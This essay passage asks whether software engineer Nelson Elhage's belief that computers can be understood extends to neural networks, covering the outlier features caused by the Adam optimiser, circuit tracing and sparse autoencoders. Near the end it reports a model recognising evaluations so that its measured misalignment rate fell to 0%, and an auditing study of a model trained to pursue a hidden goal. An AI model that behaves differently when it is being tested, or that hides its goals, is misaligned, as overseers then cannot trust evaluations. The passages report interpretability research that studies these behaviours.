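In the 2022 post, Elhage told programmers not to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to have any meaning. But the researcher Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why the large values lined up with single coordinates, since a feature that points in an arbitrary direction should be spread thinly over all coordinates.

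Elhage designed and ran the experiments. He first reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, small enough to retrain several times. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates at some point went above 6 or below −6, Dettmers's threshold for an outlier.

Any such threshold is arbitrary, so Elhage suggested using kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a state vector should follow a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. Outliers raise it quickly, and adding a single value of 20 to 1,279 normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 takes it to about 74. The kurtosis of the model's state vectors was far above 3. It fell to almost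 exactly 3 when the team randomly rotated the same vectors, so the large values depended on the choice of coordinates.

The team started with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the state before each layer processes it. The standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it doesn't treat all directions alike. The team trained a model with a version that treats all directions alike. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme, which ruled out layer normalisation as the cause.

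Numerical precision was harder to rule out. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and lose accuracy when they add very large numbers to very small ones, so a model might do better by keeping a large feature in its own coordinate. The team tested this by rotating the trained model's matrices. The loss stayed at about 3.02, changing less than it does between training runs with different random starting weights, so the finished model evidently didn't need its special coordinates.

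Training might still have needed them, so the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer computed in the same set of coordinates, but information travelled between layers in a different set. In the other, each read from the residual stream and each write to it had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. But in the model whose layers shared coordinates, the outliers reappeared in those coordinates, about as strongly as in the original. In the model with separate rotations, only slight traces remained. The outliers therefore depended on the coordinates in which the layers compute, which the team took as strong evidence against numerical precision as the cause.

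That left Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam keeps running statistics for each weight and uses them to scale that weight's updates, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. The argument about rotation was right about the architecture but left out the training process. As the 2020 essay would suggest, behaviour that made no sense at one layer made sense in terms of the layer beneath. This time Elhage had a theory that predicted a definite number and a working model to compare each variant with, both of which he had lacked with Pong. The team still blamed Adam only provisionally, because it had reached that conclusion by elimination and another mechanism might have been involved.

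Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser whose steps don't depend on the choice of coordinates. With Adam, the kurtosis rose more than 100 above the normal value of 3. With stochastic gradient descent, it stayed near 3 throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

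The two optimisers differ in other ways, so a better test keeps Adam and changes only its coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that computes its statistics in rotated coordinates, which almost eliminates the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports a similar reduction from rotation with two optimisers, in models of 130 million parameters. It also finds that some architectures are more prone to outliers than others, so Adam is probably the main cause but not the only influence. *S2D* (2026) builds on this explanation. It treats the extreme values as a preventable by-product of this kind of optimiser and proposes a way to suppress them during training, so that engineers can store a model's activations at lower precision.

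## Who cites the essay, and does its belief hold for neural networks?

Ben Kuhn, then at the money-transfer company Wave, put *Computers can be understood* first in his July 2020 list, *Essays on programming I think about a lot*. He writes that the essay's attitude is one of the things that made the biggest difference to his effectiveness as an engineer. Elhage is the only author with two essays on the list; the other is about software performance.

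Kuhn later joined Anthropic too, but the essay doesn't seem to have led him there. He mentions neither Elhage nor interpretability in *Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic*. He says he joined because he was worried about the pace of AI progress and thought Anthropic had a good team, and he expected to help the company manage its growth. The post is undated, but he describes the company as about two years old and Claude as still in private testing, which suggests he wrote it in early 2023.

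A handful of web searches found no interpretability paper, course or hiring page that cites the essay by name. They could easily have missed a footnote or a reading list, but the essay doesn't look like a standard reference in the field. Interpretability researchers do recommend Elhage's other writing. For example, Nanda and Smith suggest *Transformers for software engineers* in a guide for newcomers.

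Some of them hold the same attitude without citing him. Neel Nanda, who worked on Garcon with Elhage, has described the field's premise as being that models learn algorithms people can understand. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic compares the work to "reverse-engineering neural networks like binary programs". It asks for people who are extremely curious about unfamiliar domains and will dig into new layers of the stack to find bottlenecks, and it lists work on Garcon as a sample project. Elhage may well have influenced this team, since he worked on it, but that is no evidence that the essay did.

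The advertisement requires no research experience, but the advice to applicants in Anthropic's April 2025 research update is more cautious. According to the update, senior engineers' technical depth is essential, but they usually have to learn the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to basic science, where many of the most important questions have no clear answers yet. Elhage could reassure programmers that somebody had often already found and published the answer they needed, but there is rarely a published answer to why a language model wrote a particular word.

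### A complete recording that nobody can read

Elhage claims that every behaviour has a cause and that people can understand it. The first part is easier to defend for neural networks than for most software. A researcher with access to a model can read every number in it, and the operations on those numbers are simple, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains. The model has no closed component whose behaviour an engineer has to guess.

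The philosopher Eric Schliesser is less hopeful about finding causes in practice. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), he argues that when a process that relies on a language model fails, investigators can't be confident which instructions or internal states produced the bad output. He sees no equivalent for language models of the flight recorders that help investigators work back from a plane crash.

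The comparison to a crash investigation understates the evidence a developer could have, because an investigator can't repeat the flight. A company that keeps the model, the prompt and the random choices made during the run can repeat the computation and save every activation, apart from small rounding differences that occasionally change the output. But the saved activations are hard to interpret because they are billions of numbers with no labels.

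Whether a person could ever understand the cause is a separate matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On their account, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to meet four conditions:

- It concerns the model itself, rather than the wider system around it.
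- It refers to things that really exist inside the model.
- It gives the causal steps that lead from input to output.
- An experiment could show it to be false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Researchers need a standard for rejecting plausible stories about a network because such stories are easy to invent. But defining a good explanation doesn't guarantee that people can understand the explanations a network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can understand them explanatory optimism, and they consider it necessary for the field to succeed. It is very close to Elhage's belief, though Elhage had two decades of successful debugging to support his.

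### Tracing a single output

Reverse engineering is the only one of Elhage's three ways to find a cause that is available for a trained network. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is the closest thing to his single-shot debugging. Anthropic's researchers used it on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the final output, and removed the parts that mattered little. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output. The graph also contains "error nodes" for the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce.

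One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the explanation, the team replaced the activations of the Texas features with those of California features taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", a result that a merely plausible explanation would have been unlikely to predict.

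The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A quarter is impressive for a system nobody designed by hand, but far short of Elhage's "essentially any question". The published examples come from the prompts where the method worked.

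The April 2025 update describes one of the failures. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey studied a request for dangerous information that disguised its key word. The model refused both this request and the undisguised version, and they expected to find the same cause. Features for the specific dangerous act had driven the refusal of the undisguised request. In the graph for the disguised request, features for the general topic led straight to features for harmful requests. But the topic feature they suspected was even more active on a harmless question that the model answered, so it couldn't explain the refusal by itself. When they traced the harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes.

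Chen and Lindsey could still make a prediction from the graph. It showed almost no influence from the verb that made the request dangerous, so replacing that verb with a harmless one should have made no difference. When they tried this, the model refused again and wrongly described the harmless request as a dangerous one. They could explain the mistake, because suppressing the features for naming the topic reduced the activation of the features behind the wrong verb to 1% of its original value. They suspect that the disguise resembled tricks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

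The researchers also found that some of their published feature displays were misleading. Several features seemed specific to the dangerous act only because the displays drew on a narrow dataset. One of them also responded to usernames that happened to contain the topic word. Feature names are the researchers' own guesses, whereas a programmer who finds a variable called *timeout* can usually trust that its author meant something by the name.

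*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does and checking the description. Each step has unsolved problems. Researchers often split a network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The rewriting loses information. When researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Descriptions can mislead in the way Chen and Lindsey found, and researchers seldom know the right answer to check them against.

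Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, adds the problem of self-repair. When a researcher switches off one component of a network, others may compensate, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. This weakens Elhage's method of changing one thing at a time, because a component that matters a great deal can appear unimportant when it is removed.

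### Looking for a small core

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its knowledge of those objects is stored in millions of weights. They conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that defines it than through its trained weights.

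That core doesn't allow the kind of prediction Elhage wants. Knowing the phases of bash let him predict what an unfamiliar line would do, but nobody can read the training code and predict that a model will reach Austin by first identifying Texas. A core that allowed such predictions would have to be in the trained weights, and we should expect training to produce one only if compact rules are a good way to reduce the error.

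The belief sometimes holds for neural networks. Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, describes the progress in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, even without the MLP layers, which the explanation left out. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. These circuits are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. The team checked them by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value, which removes the information those parts normally carry.

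These circuits come from new models the team trained to have very few connections, so they don't show that existing models contain circuits this simple. Gao thinks the techniques could be extended to existing models, but calls this a guess. He also says neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolates.

Small size doesn't guarantee a small core either. *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, presents models that nobody has interpreted, even though they have fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. An engineer could print all the weights of an AlgZoo model on a few sheets of paper, so neither the amount of data nor lack of access can be the main obstacle to understanding it.

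Some critics argue that even fully understanding a system's parts would not be enough to predict its behavior. They rely on computational irreducibility, meaning that no simplified model can reach a system's result faster than the system itself. A system can be irreducible even if its rules are simple and its starting point is known exactly. If an AI agent in a changing environment is such a system, the quickest way to learn what it will do is to let it run. Coarse predictions might still be possible, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

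This objection is stronger against prediction than against explanation. Ordinary programs can be irreducible too, but engineers still debug them, because after a crash people can often reconstruct events that nobody could have forecast. But AI safety researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested. The objection is strong there, and finding a small core of rules would not remove it.

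### Is the digging worth it?

Elhage warned in his follow-up that detailed knowledge loses its value when a system keeps changing. By that standard, studying a particular language model in detail is a poor use of effort. Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, and by June 2026 Schliesser was drawing diagrams with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. A map of one model's circuits becomes less useful when the model is replaced, but knowledge of general mechanisms, such as induction heads, stays useful for longer.

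Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has concluded that full reverse engineering should no longer be its main goal. His December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, includes an example from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate was 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the evaluation, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

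The researchers understood very little of the model's internals, and the simple subtraction worked at least as well as the features from sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind takes the case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. The case shows that a crude intervention can expose a problem, but the 8% is harder to interpret because changing a model's activations can have side effects. The team acknowledges that these are difficult to distinguish from behaviour the model had been hiding.

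Nanda's own experience pushed him in the same direction. His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of the year it improved the autoencoders' scores but learned little about whether they were useful. The team had expected detectors built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods were better at detecting concepts the researchers already had in mind. One such method is the probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes".

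His team now tries the simplest method first, as Elhage advised programmers to do, and measures progress on concrete tasks. The team still considers full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to abandon it.

Researchers disagree about what those concrete tasks should measure. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply to Nanda's programme, objects that attempts to understand a model then have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't try to understand it. Research then survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything.

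The objection is fair for some tasks, but a task can also test understanding directly. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. They had access to the model and its training data, and they used interpretability alongside searches of the data and questions to the model. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. The comparison is small and doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, but it judges the teams by whether they found the cause, which is how Elhage would judge a debugging method.

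Gao defends the ambitious aim by comparing it to debugging software. He likens testing a model from the outside to debugging with print statements, each of which gives a little information and may mislead, whereas opening a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also compares fixes that nobody understands to changing configuration options until broken software works again, since nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working. He expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he values knowing why a method works over evidence that it works now. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests.

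A commenter on Gao's post doubts even a more modest goal, that a person could answer any particular question about a model, given enough time. To be certain of one answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it, which requires understanding the rest of the network. In its modest form, Elhage's belief was that anyone can understand one layer as deeply as they need to. This works for software because abstraction layers limit what an engineer has to check, as the kernel does in Evans's example of the Python program. Researchers have not yet found boundaries in a trained network that they can trust in the same way.
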